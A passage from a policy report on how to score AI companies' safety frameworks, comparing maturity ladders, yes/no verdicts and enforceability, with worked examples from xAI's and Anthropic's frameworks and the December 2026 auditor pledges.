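Scorers can also use a middle answer to avoid a difficult decision. A simple safeguard is to require anyone who chooses "partial" to write down what the company did and what is missing. If the scorer can't name a missing part, the answer is probably yes, and if they can't name anything the company did, it is probably no.

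### Levels made of yes/no practices

The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, Version 2.1* (2022) bases its levels on individual practices. It has 356 practices in ten domains, such as managing access or responding to incidents. An organisation gets a separate level from 0 to 3 in each domain. At level 1, it performs some basic practices, perhaps ad hoc. At level 2, it performs more practices, documents its procedures and provides adequate resources. At level 3, it also has policies, assigns responsibility to trained staff and tracks whether the work is effective.

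An organisation first rates each practice as fully, largely, partially or not implemented. "Fully" and "largely" count as a yes, and the other two count as a no. To earn a level in a domain, the organisation needs a yes for every practice at that level and all lower levels.

The practices for keeping an inventory of equipment and software show how the levels build on one another:

| Level | What the organisation does |
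|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the assets that matter most to its work, at least in an ad hoc way |
| 2 | Adds assets that an attacker could exploit, sets priorities among them, and records details such as each asset's location and owner |
| 3 | Lists every asset, updates the list at set times and after set events, and destroys data before reusing or discarding equipment |

Suppose an organisation has a complete, up-to-date inventory but doesn't record where its assets are or who owns them. It has met part of level 3 and missed part of level 2, so it gets level 1. Even if it performed every other practice in the domain, it would get the same score as an organisation that performed only the level 1 practices.

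ISO's standard is stricter about the lower levels than the Department of Energy's rule, which lets an organisation reach the top level with small gaps everywhere. Under ISO's standard, a process reaches a level if assessors rate everything at that level as at least largely achieved and everything below it as fully achieved. An organisation therefore has to close any small gaps at its current level before it moves up.

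Both rules are cumulative, like the staged ratings of the 1993 software model. This makes sense if the higher practices depend on the lower ones. An organisation can't list all its assets without listing the most important ones, but it can list them all without recording where each one is. When steps are independent like this, an organisation that misses a lower step gets no credit for the higher steps it has completed.

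A scorer can test the order before using it. In the 1940s the sociologist Louis Guttman pointed out that if items form a true ladder, a person's total is enough to predict their answer to each item. Researchers conventionally want at least 90% of answers to fit this pattern. For safety frameworks, a scorer could answer every question for all twelve companies and count the answers that don't fit. If there were many, the items would work better as a checklist.

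The cumulative rule also magnifies scoring mistakes. Suppose a framework meets all six steps of a ladder, and a scorer has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it on each one. The framework would reach the top only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). A mistake on the lowest step would drop its score from six to zero, whereas a simple count would drop it by one point.

The Department of Energy warns that reaching the highest level in every domain may not be the best use of an organisation's money, and recommends choosing a target for each domain. AI companies face the same choice, but a public scorecard may need to set the targets for them, because a weak safeguard mostly endangers people outside the company.

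### A ladder for risk thresholds

The ladder below applies the cumulative rule to paragraph II, the Seoul clause on risk thresholds. It is an illustration written for this report, and no group uses it.

| Step | Question | What earns a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Published | Does the framework state a risk threshold? | At least one stated level of capability or risk, and not just a mention that thresholds exist |
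| 2. Specific | Is there one for each risk? | A threshold for every severe risk the framework covers |
| 3. Measurable | Could an outsider with the test results tell whether a model had crossed it? | A stated test or observable condition for every threshold |
| 4. Tied to action | Must the company do something if a model crosses it? | A named action with "will" or "must" |
| 5. Justified | Does evidence support the threshold? | Published reasons or data showing why the risk below it is acceptable |
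| 6. Checked | Does an outsider check it? | A required review by someone independent of the company |

The step on action comes from paragraph IV. The last two steps go further than the Seoul text, in which companies promise to explain their thresholds but not to prove them or have them reviewed. A company could therefore keep its promise without reaching the top step.

xAI (2026), the version of the company's framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, is a useful test because it combines a firm condition with very little detail. It covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

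| Step | Answer | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| Published | No | "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but the framework does not state the tiers |
| Specific | No | xAI applies "acceptance criteria to each identified risk", also unstated |
| Measurable | No | The decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" |
| Tied to action | Yes | xAI "will only proceed" if it determines that the risks are acceptable |
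| Justified | No | It promises "state-of-the-art risk estimation methods" but gives no estimates |
| Checked | No | The section on accepting risk mentions "human expert red-teaming", but no independent review |

xAI's framework is therefore at level 0. A lenient scorer might pass it on publication, because xAI says that its models apply heightened safeguards when a user clearly intends to develop weapons of mass destruction. But that is a trigger based on what a user asks for. Paragraph II is about the risk a model poses, so the stricter answer seems right.

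xAI gets a yes for action, a higher step, without meeting the lower ones. A scorer could ignore that yes (level 0), count it (one out of six) or use the highest step reached (level 4). Level 4 would be badly misleading, because although "We will only proceed if the risk is acceptable" is a firm promise, without a threshold xAI has promised only to follow its own judgement. The higher step depends on the lower ones here, so the cumulative rule's result, level 0, is fair. The scorecard should still print all six answers, because the firm wording would become valuable as soon as xAI published a threshold.

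An earlier version of the framework, xAI (2025), dated 20 August 2025, scores higher. It covered malicious use and loss of control, and the forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes a threshold for each. xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, the honesty test described earlier. Those thresholds are published, specific and measurable, and they were conditions for deployment. But xAI said it "may utilize" its thresholds, so a strict scorer would stop at level 3. On this ladder xAI fell from level 3 to level 0 in ten months, while a yes/no indicator for having a framework would have stayed at 1.

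However, according to the post, both thresholds are near-meaningless because meeting them is little evidence that a model is safe. This is a problem with the ladder as well as with xAI.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. Some details are fairly precise. For example, the research threshold covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. But Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Every threshold must be measurable for a policy to score above level 2 on the ladder, so this one scores level 2.

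xAI's 2025 framework would therefore rank above Anthropic's current policy, even though Anthropic's thresholds describe the dangers much more directly. Few readers would accept that order. One remedy is to move "justified" ahead of "measurable", which would stop xAI's 2025 version at level 2. Another is to require evidence that the test measures the risk in question, which a test of everyday honesty would struggle to provide for loss of control.

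It would also be better to score the outside check as a separate item than as a step on the ladder. Anthropic plans to have outsiders review its risk reports, which set out its overall assessment of the risk from its models. Anthropic (2026) records an April 2026 change that lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic gets no credit for this on the ladder because its policy has already failed a lower step. Yet an outside expert could usefully criticise a threshold that nobody can measure precisely, and a review may be most useful in that case.

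### Verdicts for dated promises, levels for quality

A commitment with a deadline needs a yes/no check. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy and reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It said the delay had let its staff improve the tests. Anthropic would get a no for the deadline, but its score for the quality of the evaluations might well have gone up. Combining the two results in one number would hide either the missed deadline or the good work.

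Six companies will soon face a similar test. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House on dates for carrying out an accord they signed in September. By the end of the month, they are to hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the other deadlines and notes that the pledges are voluntary. The last column of the table is this report's suggestion.

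| Deadline | Commitment | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Yes/no for the team, levels for its authority and resources |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Yes/no for the hiring, levels for the audit |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Yes/no for the announcement, levels for its content |
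| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Yes/no, if the company publishes the standards or lets an outsider confirm them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Yes/no for the meeting, but a "no" does not prove a broken promise |

Because the last commitment uses the word "aim", a company that tried to arrange the meeting and failed would have kept its word. The scorer should therefore record only whether the meeting took place.

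Even an item that looks easy to score, such as "Hire an external auditor", needs a passing bar, which the scorer should publish before the deadline so that nobody can adjust it to suit the results. A reasonable bar is that the company has signed a contract with a named firm by 31 December. A company that signs on 5 January gets a "no", but the scorecard can print the signing date next to it so that readers can tell a short delay from a refusal.

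A company's silence about an auditor is harder to score. The companies promised to announce the roadmap, but the published terms do not require them to announce the auditor, so a company could hire one and tell only the White House. A score of "no public evidence" would therefore be more accurate than "no", and the scorer could ask the company before recording either.

A "yes" would show very little about the audit itself. Stan reports that the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a company could keep the promise on 31 December and have no findings a year later. It could also hire a firm that depends on it for other business. For one threshold in its policy, Anthropic plans a review by at least one outsider who is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested", which is a helpful list of what to look for in an auditor.

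Most of those qualities can vary separately. An auditor could be expert without being disinterested, for example, so a maturity scale would suit the audit poorly. A scorer could keep the strengths and weaknesses separate by answering yes, partial or no on the auditor's expertise, independence, access to models and records, and freedom to publish. It would be too early to give those answers on 1 January, when the auditors would barely have started, so the scorer could publish the verdicts then and the quality scores some months later.

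A company that has not hired an auditor should get a "no" for hiring one and a blank for quality. If it got the lowest quality score instead, readers would struggle to tell a broken promise from a badly kept one, which is also a problem with the Midas tracker's letter grades.

### When breaking a promise costs money

The auditor pledge is easy to break but carries no penalty. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the state's attorney general can seek a fine each time a company fails to follow its own safety framework, but companies can fill that framework with promises that are hard to break.

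If xAI had released a model that was dishonest 60% of the time on MASK under its August 2025 framework, a regulator could have compared that figure with the framework's 50% limit. Under the June 2026 framework, xAI has to determine that the risks are acceptable before it proceeds. A regulator would have to show that xAI had made no such determination or had not followed the process it described, which is much harder without internal records.

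Something close to the easier case occurred before the law took effect, when xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. xAI wrote that the model's MASK results raised no serious concerns because few people would use it as a general assistant. The forum post's objection is that the threshold contained no exception for programming models. This objection is strong, and it was possible only because xAI had published a number.

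A company that wants to avoid fines therefore has a reason to remove its numbers. xAI (2025), the December 2025 version, stated that it complied with the California law and outlined quantitative thresholds. The thresholds were gone six months later, but xAI may not have removed them to avoid fines. The new version takes much of its vocabulary from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the company may have rewritten the document for European regulators.

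SB 53 limits vagueness somewhat. A company's framework has to describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, and if the company makes a material change, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the company can describe its approach without giving a number, and it doesn't have to persuade anyone that its reasons are good.

Companies can also separate their legal duties from their broader plans. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but they scored its Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive. Anthropic says the policy may serve some regulatory requirements and that separate documents cover others, including those of SB 53. It describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Scorers should therefore state which document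 they graded and whether a regulator could enforce it, since the more comprehensive document may not be enforceable.

The same question will come up elsewhere. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), company frameworks also served as a foundation for New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

For each commitment, a scorer could add a yes/no check of whether a court with access to the company's records could tell if the company had broken it. The share of commitments that pass would show how much of a framework a regulator could enforce. SaferAI's scores don't show this separately, because they combine the firmness of a promise with its detail.

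That share should appear next to a graded score for content, not replace it. Otherwise companies could score well with promises that are easy to check but achieve little, like xAI's limit on dishonesty. Strict verdicts can also lead companies to promise less. After Anthropic missed its three-month limit by three days, it extended the limit to six months. It said this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That is a fair reason, but a company facing a fine for every late evaluation would have had the same incentive to extend its limit.
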